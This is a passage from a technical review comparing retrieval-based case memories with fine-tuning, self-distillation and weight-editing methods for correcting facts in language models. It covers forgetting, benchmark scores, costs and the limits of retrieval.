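The method relies on the teacher staying close to the original model. On the tool-use task, the model solved 42% of the problems unaided and all of them when shown a worked example. With the example, its outputs had a divergence of 0.68 from the original model's, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the examples in the ordinary way.

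Shenfeld and colleagues also taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct about natural disasters that happened after its training. The model got every detail right in 89% of its answers after self-distillation, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. On questions that depended on the new facts indirectly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, the scores were 98% and 80%. When the model learned three skills in sequence, it kept the earlier ones with self-distillation but quickly lost them with ordinary fine-tuning.

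Corrections are often bare answers, and another of their experiments shows that fine-tuning on such answers can make a model less accurate. Olmo-3-7B-Think, which reasons at length before it answers, got 31.2% of a set of medical questions right. Ordinary fine-tuning on medical answers without reasoning shortened its responses and lowered its score to 23.5%. Self-distillation on the same answers instead raised its score to 43.7%.

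The method takes about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. It did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on a model with 3 billion weights, which was too weak to learn much from an example in its prompt. Some forgetting remained even in the larger models. The student also copied odd patterns from the teacher, such as beginning an answer with "Based on the text..." when it had been given no text.

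*Learning without Overwriting* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for self-distillation's advantage, using a model that must find a route through a network of points. In self-distillation, a hint changes the teacher's choice only where the model took a wrong turn. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model on every step of the correct route, including steps it already got right. But a poorly matched teacher can add to forgetting, according to an analysis in *Denser ≠ Better* (2026).

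### Updating a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues limited the damage by changing very few weights at a time. They replaced one layer of a language model with a memory of a million slots, each with a key and a value. For each token, the layer runs four searches, finds the 32 best-matching keys in each, and combines their values. The layer resembles a case memory, except that its slots contain trained numbers that nobody can read.

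Some of these slots serve many purposes, such as grammar, and changing them would affect unrelated answers. Lin and colleagues therefore gave each slot $i$ a score

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log\frac{|B|+1}{b(i)+1}$$

where $c(i)$ counts how often the new examples use the slot, $|B|$ is the number of batches of ordinary text in a comparison set, and $b(i)$ is how many of those batches use the slot. With 1,000 comparison batches, a slot that all of them use scores zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. For a slot that only nine of them use, the logarithm is 4.6. Training changes only the highest-scoring slots, and 500 were enough for learning single facts.

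The researchers taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 facts, one at a time, and then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions it had not trained on. Its F1 score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with the sparse method, which learned the new facts at least as well. The model forgot considerably more when they updated every memory slot that the new examples used, so adding a memory layer alone is not enough to keep forgetting low.

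Most existing models have no such layer. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added memory slots to a finished model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and report in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* that it learned new facts with minimal forgetting. Both models are very small by current standards, and it isn't clear how well the method would work in a much larger one.

### Changing one fact in the weights

Weight editing replaces general training with a calculated change to a few matrices. It starts from evidence that a language model's recall of a fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's location, depends heavily on a small number of its middle layers. In these layers, a matrix $W$ turns a vector $\mathbf{k}$ that stands for the subject (the key) into a vector $\mathbf{v}$ that carries information about it (the value). To change the fact, an editor has to make $W\mathbf{k}$ equal a new value. Suresh and Hariharan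 (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give a simple form of the update in ROME, a method from 2022:

$$\Delta = \frac{(\mathbf{v} - W\mathbf{k})\,\mathbf{k}^\top}{\mathbf{k}^\top\mathbf{k}}$$

In the two-weight model, $W$ is (1, 1), the key is (1, 0) and the new value is 3. The formula gives a change of (2, 0), so $W$ becomes (3, 1), which spoils the old answer just as training did. MEMIT, from 2023, calculates one update for many facts and spreads it over several layers.

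*AlphaEdit* (2024) describes a way to protect other facts. The method collects the keys $K_0$ of facts that should stay the same and allows only changes that have no effect on them:

$$(W + \Delta)K_0 = WK_0$$

In the two-weight model, the old key is (1, 1), and the only weight changes that don't change its answer are multiples of (1, −1). Adding twice (1, −1) to the weights gives (3, −1), which answers both inputs correctly. The method finds this solution without retraining on the old example, but it must be given the old key.

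This protection is limited. In the same example, the weights cannot move in any direction once the model has to preserve both answers. A real matrix has thousands of directions, but each protected fact can use one up. The protection also covers only the keys in the sample. After Suresh and Hariharan made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, 99.3% of the edits worked, but the model's score on closely related facts had fallen from 89.5% to 69.0%.

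### Thousands of edits in a row

Early editing methods often ruined a model when researchers applied them many times. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that models edited with ROME and MEMIT first slowly lost earlier edits and other abilities, then became practically useless. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) traces some of ROME's collapses to single edits that changed the weights enormously. A corrected version of ROME avoided these collapses over 5,000 edits to GPT-J, an older model.

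AlphaEdit can handle more edits, but not an unlimited number. The original tests stopped at 3,000 edits, and Suresh and Hariharan continued to 10,000. After 5,000, the success rate on Llama-3-8B had fallen to 49.0%. An edit counts as successful if the model rates the new answer as more probable than the old one, so guessing would achieve about the same rate. By 10,000 edits, the model's F1 score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the method had run out of harmless directions. GPT-J's success rate fell to 48.3% and then recovered to 97.8%, but they could not tell whether the recovery was real. On Phi-3 and Gemma-2, which have a different internal design, fewer than half the edits worked even at 2,000.

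Newer editors handle much longer sequences. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, found that several of them share a step that they call lifelong normalisation. For each edit, the program calculates the gradient that indicates how a layer's output should change. It then subtracts the average of all such gradients so far and divides by their typical spread:

$$\tilde{z} = \frac{z - m}{\sigma}$$

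Suppose one component of this gradient is 5.2, 4.9 and 5.1 for three unrelated edits. Applied directly, the edits would all push the model in the same direction, and thousands of them would push it very far. If the program first subtracts the average of about 5, only small differences remain, and they tend to cancel out. The average becomes more accurate with each edit, which may explain why edits worked better after a long run of earlier ones than from a fresh start.

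The scores below were measured after 20,000 edits with questions from zsRE. Ma and colleagues' method, StableEdit, starts with some practice edits to establish the average.

| Editor | Llama-3-8B: edited questions (%) | Llama-3-8B: reworded (%) | Mistral-7B: edited questions (%) | Mistral-7B: reworded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | 35.8 | 44.5 | 43.6 |
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
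| AlphaEdit | 86.1 | 81.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| UltraEdit | 90.1 | 87.4 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
| StableEdit | 90.6 | 88.4 | 87.4 | 82.9 |

StableEdit still scored 72.4% on Llama after 500,000 edits from WikiBigEdit, and an edit took a tenth of a second. In a separate test of up to 30,000 edits, it largely preserved the model's general language skills.

When Ma and colleagues removed normalisation from StableEdit on Mistral, the score on edited questions from WikiBigEdit fell from 78.9% to 39.13%. The untouched model had scored 39.14%, and the other scores were also almost the same as before any editing, so without normalisation the edits had hardly changed the model. They say that performance collapses without normalisation, but this result suggests that, in this test, normalisation made the edits take effect rather than preventing damage.

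### Edited answers that fail when the question changes

In *ForgetBench*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models retained individual edits as later ones accumulated. One of their tests uses questions about invented people, such as "How old is Donald Rodriguez?" They made 500 edits to each model and retested all the earlier ones after every ten. Retention is the average accuracy on earlier edits, and the rewording effect is accuracy on reworded questions minus accuracy on the original ones.

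| Model | AlphaEdit: retention | AlphaEdit: rewording effect | UltraEdit: retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.275 | −0.053 | 0.032 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.733 | −0.161 | 0.023 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | −0.559 | 0.044 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.979 | −0.930 | 0.066 |

On DeepSeek-R1, AlphaEdit kept nearly every edited answer, but the model answered at most 7% of the reworded questions correctly. It had learned to respond to specific wording, which is of little use to people who phrase the question differently. AlphaEdit's losses from rewording were larger where it retained the original answers better.

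UltraEdit's results are hard to reconcile with Ma and colleagues' finding that it worked well after 20,000 edits. They applied edits in batches of 100, which gives a much better average gradient than single edits, and the two studies may also have scored answers differently. UltraEdit did far better in ForgetBench's second test, retaining 51% to 76% of the answers, but that test used multiple-choice questions about a simulated social network.

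Measured reliability depends on how answers are scored. Many studies supply the correct beginning of an answer and check whether the model predicts the next token, even if it would have started the answer wrongly. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) found that AlphaEdit's reliability on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.912 under this method to 0.604 when the model wrote the whole answer. The paper's own editor, GLIME, replays earlier edits, avoids the directions that those edits used, and trains on general examples of good and bad responses. It scored 0.830 when the model wrote whole answers and 0.800 on reworded questions, where AlphaEdit scored 0.514. But GLIME scored only 0.379 for leaving unrelated answers unchanged. The corrected version of ROME, which had survived 5,000 edits to GPT-J, scored below 0.1 on both the original and the reworded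 questions.

### What survives of the premise

The premise that fine-tuning on a correction damages other answers is too strong as a general claim, but it holds for the crudest method, which trains on the correction alone. Adding old examples or the model's own outputs to the training data, or making sparse updates, can greatly reduce the damage. These methods may require data that the operator doesn't have, extra computation or a modified model. Das and colleagues tested only the addition of old examples, with a single mixture.

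Fine-tuning, like any change to shared weights, could change the answer to any question. The operator can't tell which answers have changed without retesting, and a good average score on old benchmarks doesn't identify them. Adding a case to memory can also damage answers, but only to questions for which the retriever returns that case. An operator who keeps a log of past questions can therefore run the retriever over them and retest only those that would now receive the new case.

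## Storing corrections and training on them compared

The fifth premise of the argument for a case memory is that storing corrections compares well with training on them in accuracy and efficiency. Das et al. and Pasupat et al. each compared the two methods on the same examples, with conflicting results. Both studies used a few hundred examples at most, and their networks are now old. Newer studies cover far more corrections and other kinds of error.

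### Half a million changed facts

The largest of these studies is *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* by Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), which introduced WikiBigEdit, one of the benchmarks used to test HoReN. They compared copies of Wikidata from February to July 2024 and turned the new and changed facts into 506,035 question-answer pairs. They then sorted the pairs into eight batches by date and updated five language models, each with seven or eight billion weights, on each batch in turn.

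One of their methods is a simple case memory, although they call it RAG. It stores every question with its answer, finds the two stored questions most similar to a new one, and puts both pairs in the prompt. For fine-tuning, they trained low-rank matrices (LoRA) on each batch in turn. They also tried model merging, which moves the weights only a quarter of the way towards the result of each round of training:

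$$w_{\mathrm{merged}} = 0.75\,w_{\mathrm{before}} + 0.25\,w_{\mathrm{trained}}$$

If training on a batch moves a weight from 1 to 3, merging sets it to 1.5, and training on the next batch starts from there. These are the average scores over the five models and all eight batches.

| Method | Changed facts (%) | Reworded (%) | Reworded in a character's voice (%) | Two-step questions (%) | Facts that should stay the same (%) |
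|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 45.4 | 43.3 | 37.7 | 40.1 | 45.0 |
| Case memory | 97.1 | 84.3 | 72.6 | 48.6 | 54.1 |
| LoRA | 52.8 | 47.2 | 39.2 | 36.7 | 37.7 |
| LoRA with merging | 63.3 | 58.3 | 53.2 | 47.4 | 55.7 |

The scores presumably give credit for partly correct answers, since the uncorrected models score about 45% although Thede and colleagues count 82% of the questions as unsolved. The memory's 97.1% is expected, because the retriever only has to find the identical question. Its 26-point lead on reworded questions matters more. It still led by 19 points when the questions were written in the voice of a pirate or a world-weary detective.

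On two-step questions, the memory did barely better than merging. It searched only once, with the whole question, and found both needed facts for just 10% of these questions. Even when it found both, the models rarely combined them.

In the last column, accuracy on the facts that should stay the same rose by nine points, so the retrieved pairs must have changed many of those answers, although Thede and colleagues say that the memory's corrections stay local because the weights don't change. Most of the changes were evidently improvements, perhaps because the pairs showed the model what form of answer to give, but the average doesn't show how many right answers became wrong.

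Fine-tuning without merging worked fairly well for the first 100,000 facts and then declined. On Mistral-7B, it lowered the average on the changed facts from 48.8% before any training to 29.2%. With merging, the model learned less from the early batches but forgot very little, and later training improved some answers about earlier facts. The memory also got worse at reworded questions from older batches as newer pairs competed with the old ones in the search.

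The weight-editing methods did worst. On Llama-2-7B, ROME and MEMIT collapsed within a few hundred edits. WISE, which stores changed copies of some weights and chooses between them for each question, had lost its gains by 10,000 edits. Thede and colleagues' conclusion that such methods are unsuitable for long sequences of edits is now out of date, because StableEdit still worked on Llama after 500,000 edits from the same benchmark. But its score was well below the 99.2% that the case memory reached on Llama-3-8B.

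These results favour storing corrections when they are facts that users ask about directly. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of systems with lasting memory, cites another benchmark, from 2025, in which an external memory also outperformed changes to the weights. In WikiBigEdit, however, the memory roughly doubled the time the models needed to process a question, while fine-tuning added almost none. For operators who can't accept the extra time, the best of the other methods that Thede and colleagues tested was training with merging.

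### One prompt for every question

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) seems at first to contradict this. It compares eight methods on Qwen3-8B and concludes that changing only the prompt is insufficient for most kinds of change.

Two of the eight methods leave the model's weights unchanged. GEPA has a language model repeatedly rewrite the prompt and keeps the best-scoring versions, while ACE edits its playbook of advice. Four methods change the weights: ordinary fine-tuning, self-distillation (which limits forgetting by training the model on its own outputs), and two forms of reinforcement learning called GRPO and SDPO. Of the remaining two, Cartridges compresses the training material into a saved state that the model loads before each question, and In-place TTT adjusts some weights while the model processes an input, then resets them.

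In the first test, each method learned three tasks in a row from 500 examples each: choosing software tools, answering questions about financial reports, and answering biology questions. GEPA gained almost 40 points on the financial questions, then lost nearly all of them when it moved on to biology. ACE showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. Only self-distillation ended at or above its starting level on all three tasks.

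Some of GEPA's loss may reflect answer format more than ability. Each task requires a different answer format, and an answer in the wrong format scores zero. A prompt tuned for lettered biology answers could therefore lead the model to put a correct financial answer in the wrong format. The test sets were also small, with 50 to 128 questions, so a gap of a few points means little.

The second test used facts that changed in Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. In each of three rounds, the methods learned from 500 changed facts or the articles that contained them. The testers then asked about 50 changed facts and 50 that had stayed the same. GEPA did best on the changed facts, with a score of 0.24 in the last round, but its score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation had been very successful on the three tasks, but here its score on unchanged facts fell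 from 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO improved on the changed facts by an average of 1.6 points without a matching loss on the unchanged ones.

Most of this damage disappeared in a cleaner version of the test. Many of the recorded changes were only new formatting or reordered lists. The cleaner version left these out and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, and scores on the unchanged facts stayed almost flat. Ordinary fine-tuning and self-distillation did no harm but didn't learn the changed facts either. GRPO and SDPO rose from a starting score of 0.17 to about 0.22 in the last round.

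Even the best of these scores are far below those on WikiBigEdit. One possible reason is that the 500 training facts may not include the 50 test facts, since the paper lists the two sets separately. In that case, training on the first set could hardly teach a model the second. GEPA had an advantage here because it selected its prompts by their scores on the test set's changed facts.

The study neither refutes nor supports the argument for a case memory, because none of its eight methods searches a store for each question. GEPA and ACE put one prompt before every question, so revising it for biology also affects finance, much as changing shared weights would. A case memory keeps its financial cases when somebody adds biology cases, and the retriever should still return the financial ones for a question about a company's revenue. The biology cases can interfere only if the retriever returns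 them by mistake.

### Missing facts

Shenfeld and colleagues compared retrieval with several kinds of training in their experiment on recent natural disasters. Retrieval produced fully correct answers to 91% of the questions and scored 100% on those that depended on the new facts indirectly. Self-distillation, one of the training methods, scored only two points lower on each measure. These are the best results retrieval could give, because the experimenters supplied the right article for every question. Training on the articles' text alone produced fully correct answers only 9% of the time. An operator who trains a model on a fact therefore needs to turn it into questions and answers first.

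Training has outperformed retrieval in at least one study. In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about events of 2024. Each question required more than one piece of information. With neither retrieval nor fine-tuning, Mistral-7B answered 27.6% correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing. It reached 65.4% with retrieved passages and 81.3% after fine-tuning on questions and answers. The ranking was the same for two other models.

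However, the design favoured fine-tuning. The training questions came from the same passages as the test questions, although a different language model had written them. The trained model also had an added component that only chose among the four options, and it may have learned how such questions are usually built. The retrieval system received passages and three general examples. A case memory could have stored all the training questions, but Yang and colleagues didn't test one.

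How a stored fact is worded also affects whether the model uses it. In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, Shepard (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct an outdated text with a correction beside it. The model used the correction more than nine times in ten when the correction named the question it answered, but only about one time in ten when it gave just a labelled value. A question-answer pair always names its question, which may be one reason the simple memory did so well on WikiBigEdit. Wrong entries are dangerous for the same reason, because the model adopted false values almost as readily when they named the question. On two-step questions, where a realistic correction seldom resembles the question, the model used a single correction only about a third of the time.

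A memory therefore works better for facts that change often or that users ask about directly. For a stable fact that bears on many questions, training can work equally well if the operator can produce enough practice questions. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) similarly recommends changing the weights for knowledge that is stable, often needed and well checked, and notes that an external store makes it much easier to trace, expire or delete a single record.

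### Misread questions, missing skills and wrong style

A model may misread a question even when it has all the facts it needs. There is strong evidence that a memory helps with such errors, but few studies compare it with training. MemPrompt's stored clarifications greatly improved GPT-3's understanding of questions about words, but nobody fine-tuned GPT-3 on the same clarifications. The two direct comparisons, which tested whether a model could choose a relation or command it had never seen, gave opposite results. CBR-KBQA with added cases beat mixed fine-tuning by 13 points, while a full retraining of T5 beat CASPER's updated memory by 27 points. Different amounts and methods of training probably account for much of the difference.

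Skills are harder to add through examples alone. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as heating or cleaning an object. The untrained model completed 29.9% of the tasks. It completed 83.6% with similar past episodes in its prompt, and 94.1% after LoRA training on a scripted expert's successful episodes, which was more than the expert completed.

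The test tasks were close to the training tasks, which suits fine-tuning, so Ferraz and colleagues then held out whole groups of tasks. A model trained to clean objects might have to heat one, for example. Training the model to use retrieved episodes substantially improved its results on the unfamiliar tasks. An operator can train a model to follow examples in general and use the memory to supply examples for a new task. CASPER's designers had a similar aim when they replaced familiar labels with random numbers.

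A memory may be unable to teach some skills because the model can't carry out the steps it is shown. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* also tested agents on chains of dependent actions in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. Qwen3-8B failed every chain with more than one step. After training on a stronger model's successful attempts, it completed 40% of the three-step chains. ACE's written advice raised a larger model's success on these chains from 32.4% to 46.5%, but that model could already do some of them. The study didn't try the advice on Qwen3-8B.

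The clearest case for training is style. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked language models and trained writers to imitate well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Expert readers then compared the excerpts without knowing their source. When the models had only instructions and a few examples, the readers strongly favoured the human imitations as truer to the author's style (odds ratio 0.16, where 1 means no preference). After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, the odds ratio rose to 8.16, and the readers chose the model's excerpt about 74% of the time.

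*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a similar reversal. Experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of comparisons when the models had only a prompt, but preferred the model's text in 62% after fine-tuning. The training used far more text than the prompts contained, which may explain part of the difference, though training on more books made little difference among the fine-tuned models. The prompted models, such as GPT-4o, were also from 2024, and newer ones may imitate a style better from a few examples. Few operators need a model to write like a novelist, but they could have the same difficulty with a company's tone of voice, which affects every sentence and which no single retrieved case can convey.

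### What each remedy costs

Adding a case to memory takes almost no compute, but the retrieved cases lengthen the prompt for every later question, and longer prompts take more compute to process. Fine-tuning takes more compute up front but doesn't lengthen later prompts. Which method uses less compute overall depends on how many questions the system answers before the next round of corrections.

Suppose an operator has 500 corrections for a model with 8 billion weights. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, a round of training on 500 examples took at most an hour on eight H100 processors, which would cost at most $24 at an assumed rent of $3 per processor-hour. If the operator keeps 10,000 past questions for testing, and answering each one again takes 1,000 tokens at $1 per million tokens, retesting all of them after training costs $10. After adding cases, the operator needs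 to retest only the questions that would now retrieve a new case. If these are 2% of the total, retesting costs $0.20.

Cases vary greatly in length. WikiBigEdit's pairs average about 14 tokens, so retrieving two adds about 28 tokens to each question. Cases that contain database queries are much longer. If each has 100 tokens and the system retrieves 20 of them, as CBR-KBQA does, they add 2,000 tokens.

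| | Memory with short pairs | Memory with long queries | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to apply the corrections | Seconds | Seconds | Up to an hour |
| Training | None | None | $24 |
| Retesting | $0.20 | $0.20 | $10 |
| Extra tokens per question | 28 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Extra cost per 100,000 questions | $2.80 | $200 | $0 |

The two remedies cost the same after $N$ questions, where

$$N = \frac{T + R_w - R_m}{t\,p}$$

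Here $T$ is the cost of training, $R_w$ and $R_m$ are the costs of retesting after changing the weights and after adding to the memory, $t$ is the number of extra tokens per question, and $p$ is the price of a token. $N$ is 33.80/0.000028, or about 1.2 million questions, with short pairs and about 17,000 with long queries. A busy service that retrieves long cases could therefore spend less by training every day.

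The estimate optimistically assumes that the first training run succeeds. In the same study, ordinary fine-tuning made the model collapse within about one round when the step size was ten times the one finally chosen. An operator who needs four attempts, and retests after each, pays four times as much, and both thresholds rise accordingly. Training through a model provider might be cheaper. Chakrabarty and colleagues assume a price of $25 per million tokens for ChatGPT, so three passes over 500 examples of 200 tokens each would cost $7.50.

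Extra tokens also increase processing time. They doubled it in WikiBigEdit, where the questions are so short that two retrieved pairs are longer than the question itself. Two short pairs would add little in an assistant whose prompts already contain thousands of tokens. Retrieving 100 pairs instead of one tripled the time.

A memory system can reduce how much text the model has to process. *PANINI* (Rajesh, Holur and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that converts documents into linked question-answer pairs when they arrive and retrieves only the pairs. It used 2 to 30 times fewer tokens of retrieved material than competing systems and had the highest average score on six sets of questions. *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026) notes that having a model criticise and revise each answer typically doubles or triples the tokens for every question. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, storing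 the feedback once and retrieving it later gave scores comparable to those from revising each answer, at a cost much closer to that of the plain model.

All these sums are small compared with the cost of people's time. TeachMe's users needed almost four minutes per correction, so 500 corrections would take about 32 hours. Both methods require this work. Fine-tuning may also require a person to judge the answers that changed, which the estimate leaves out. Rajesh and colleagues also warn that further training can disturb a model's earlier instruction-following and safety training, with no generally reliable way to restore it short of repeating that training.

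Training ties the corrections to one model, too. The designers of SPARQL-LLM moved to a newer language model and kept their collection of examples, whereas an operator who had trained the corrections into the old model would have to train the new one as well. And if a correction turns out to be wrong, the operator can delete a case. *Always-On Agents* notes that an edit to the weights leaves no record of which fact it overwrote or how to restore it. (A saved copy of the old weights would undo the change, but along with everything the model had learned since.)

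Cost and speed both favor storing corrections in memory first and training on them later, as Pasupat and colleagues proposed for urgent changes. The operator can wait until enough corrections have accumulated to justify a training run. Shepard likewise proposes serving corrections beside an outdated store until the next rebuild. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes systems that combine memory and training, but lists several unsettled questions, including which should prevail when the memory and the weights conflict. For instance, an operator who trains a correction into the weights has to decide whether to delete the stored case. If the case stays and the fact changes again, a model with up-to-date weights may still give the old answer from its memory.

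## Keeping a growing memory of corrections accurate

A correction that works at first may stop working later, or it may spoil an older answer, because the model's input has room for only a few of the stored cases. The last premise of the argument for storing corrections is that the method keeps its advantages as corrections accumulate.

### How a new case can spoil an old answer

Suppose a system retrieves two cases for each question (*k* = 2), and a user asks, "What are the colours of the university where Angela Merkel studied?" The query needs one relation from a person to a university and another from the university to its colours. An operator then adds a case about mascots to correct the answer to a different question. The similarities to the Merkel question are invented for this example.

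| Stored question | Relation | Similarity | Retrieved before | Retrieved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What are Stanford's colours? | colours | 0.94 | Yes | Yes |
| What is Stanford's mascot? (new) | mascot | 0.90 | – | Yes |
| Where did Jacinda Ardern study? | education | 0.80 | Yes | No |

The mascot case has displaced the only case with the education relation. Unless the reuse module can supply that relation from its weights, a previously correct answer becomes wrong even though no weight has changed. An operator who checks only the question about mascots won't notice the new error.

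With a larger *k*, a case can stay in the list after more new cases are added. A case in place $r$ drops out once $k - r + 1$ new cases outrank it, so with *k* = 20, a case in fifth place drops out when the sixteenth new case outranks it. A single correction will rarely do damage in such a system, but hundreds of corrections on similar subjects could.

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of displacement in *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents*. They took 50 travel-planning scenarios in which one stored entry updated an earlier fact, retrieved three entries for each question, and then added eight more entries of various kinds. Before the additions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro followed the update 84% of the time.

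| Eight added entries | Keyword search: update retrieved (%) | Keyword search: update followed (%) | Embedding search: update retrieved (%) | Embedding search: update followed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 100 | 84 | 92 | 80 |
| Unrelated | 100 | 82 | 82 | 66 |
| Repeated history | 66 | 50 | 48 | 38 |
| Conflicting values for the same item | 34 | 34 | 54 | 40 |

With embedding search, even unrelated entries displaced the right one from the results. With keyword search and conflicting entries, retrieval caused the entire loss, because the model followed the update every time it received it. The number of entries mattered less than their content. In a separate test, growing the memory from 3 entries to 135 lowered the average score only from 51.0% to 45.5%.

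On four other collections, the score fell as outdated values accumulated, by 72 to 94 points with keyword search but by only 4 to 12 points with embedding search. Neither kind of search is always safer, so Ding and colleagues trained a small program to choose how much weight to give each kind for each question. When its training included examples with conflicting entries, the share of correct answers on difficult updates in the travel scenarios rose from 38.6% to 68.6%.

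### Duplicates, contradictions and expired facts

Several people may report the same mistake, and each report may become a case. If five near-identical cases fill five places, the model learns no more from them than from one. In *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents*, Kerestecioglu, Robsky and colleagues (2026) used a method based on removing duplicates to shrink a store built from 13,000 software issues by 58%. On a benchmark of personal chats, their whole system answered 70.1% of questions correctly, about the same as searching the raw records (71.2%).

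Two cases with the same relation aren't necessarily duplicates, because different wordings can match different questions. An operator should merge them if they match the same questions and otherwise keep both.

Two corrections may contradict each other because the users who gave them mean different things by the same words. Both corrections are then right, and each should apply only to the user who gave it. Madaan and colleagues tested MemPrompt with one user at a time and expected incompatible entries to become a problem with many users. They suggest that groups of similar users could share some entries, and that another component could combine several related entries into one piece of advice. If two users disagree about a fact, keeping separate memories would preserve the error, so somebody has to check the fact and remove the incorrect entry.

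Some entries are correct when added but later become outdated. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) scores assistants on whether they stop using information that has become invalid. In one comparison, 11 of 14 systems did worse on longer histories, and the score of a memory system called MemoBase fell from 68.9 to 45.6. Storing the new value doesn't guarantee that a system will use it. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents had the latest correct value among their retrieved entries in 55 difficult episodes but acted on it in only 30.

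Deleting all old entries would create other errors. The old answer is still correct for "Who was pope in 2015?", and *Let Them Sleep* (2026) reports that archiving old entries early lowered scores on questions about past states. Stating the period in the entry is safer, for example "Francis was pope from March 2013 to April 2025", so that the old and new entries no longer contradict each other.

### The limits of searching by embedding

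A retriever might also fail because one list of numbers per text can't represent every combination of cases that a question could need. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a limit of this kind. Suppose a memory holds $n$ entries, and for every possible set of $k$ entries there should be some question that ranks those $k$ above all the others, with a gap of at least $2\gamma$ in similarity. The embeddings then need a length $d$ of at least

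$$d \geq \frac{\ln \binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

Each set needs its own question embedding, and any two of these embeddings must be at least $2\gamma$ apart. Only a limited number of points that far apart fit on a sphere in $d$ dimensions.

For 10,000 cases, *k* = 20 and $\gamma$ = 0.1, the formula gives a minimum of 60 numbers per embedding. CBR-KBQA's retriever uses 768, which is well above that minimum, but the number actually needed can be higher. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the embeddings directly, without any text to represent, 100 entries needed more than 18 numbers to separate all pairs, compared with a theoretical minimum of 4. By extrapolation, embeddings of 768 numbers could at best separate all pairs among about 1.7 million entries.

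The LIMIT test looks trivial. It has 50,000 short descriptions of people and the things they like, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes apples?", each with exactly two right descriptions. All the right descriptions come from a group of 46, and the questions cover nearly every possible pair from that group. Leading embedding models struggled to find 20% of the right descriptions even when they returned 100 results. When the collection was cut to those 46 descriptions, the best model still found less than 60% of the right descriptions in its top two results. Training an embedding model on similar questions hardly helped.

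Keyword search scored nearly perfectly on LIMIT, but its score on the small version fell by almost 90% when synonyms replaced the original terms, compared with 39% for one of the embedding models. Gemini 2.5 Pro made no mistakes when given all 46 descriptions and all 1,000 questions in one prompt.

Later work suggests that the length of the embeddings is not the main cause. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, proved that a length proportional to $k \log n$ is enough for embeddings to separate right entries from wrong ones about as clearly as embeddings of any length could. A memory can therefore grow a thousandfold and need only modestly longer embeddings.

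Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, kept the stored embeddings fixed and calculated the best possible embedding for each question. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these embeddings retrieved at least 95% of the right documents, whereas real models seldom retrieved more than half. One model, after further training on part of LIMIT, handled the training questions perfectly but found only 6.8% of the right documents for the other questions. A model that stores several vectors for each text found 99.8%. Garg and Shiragur (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, prove that, for some collections, a single vector would have to be exponentially large to match several vectors of manageable size.

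Most corrections are easier to retrieve than LIMIT's documents, because any one of several cases with the right relation is usually enough. A question like the one about Merkel's university is harder because it needs a particular combination of cases. An operator can retrieve a longer list and have a language model pick the useful cases, or add keyword search for names and technical terms. If the memory holds only a few dozen cases, all of them can go into the prompt.

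### Deciding what to delete

Designers of case-based reasoners faced a related difficulty decades ago, called the utility problem. Each stored case slowed the search, and once the memory grew past a certain size, the extra search time outweighed the time the cases saved. Deleting cases restored the speed but could leave the system unable to solve some problems. Search time matters less now because embedding search is fast, but the prompt still has limited room for cases.

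In "Remembering to Forget" (1995), Barry Smyth and Mark Keane proposed a way to choose which cases to delete. They defined a case's coverage as the set of problems the system can solve with it. A case is pivotal if no other case can solve the problem it records, and auxiliary if another case covers everything it covers. Suppose case A solves questions 1, 2 and 3, case B solves 2 and 3, and case C alone solves question 4. The system can still answer all four questions without B, but it needs C to answer question 4, even if people rarely ask it. Their method deletes auxiliary cases first and pivotal ones last. An operator could estimate a case's coverage by running logged questions with only that case in memory.

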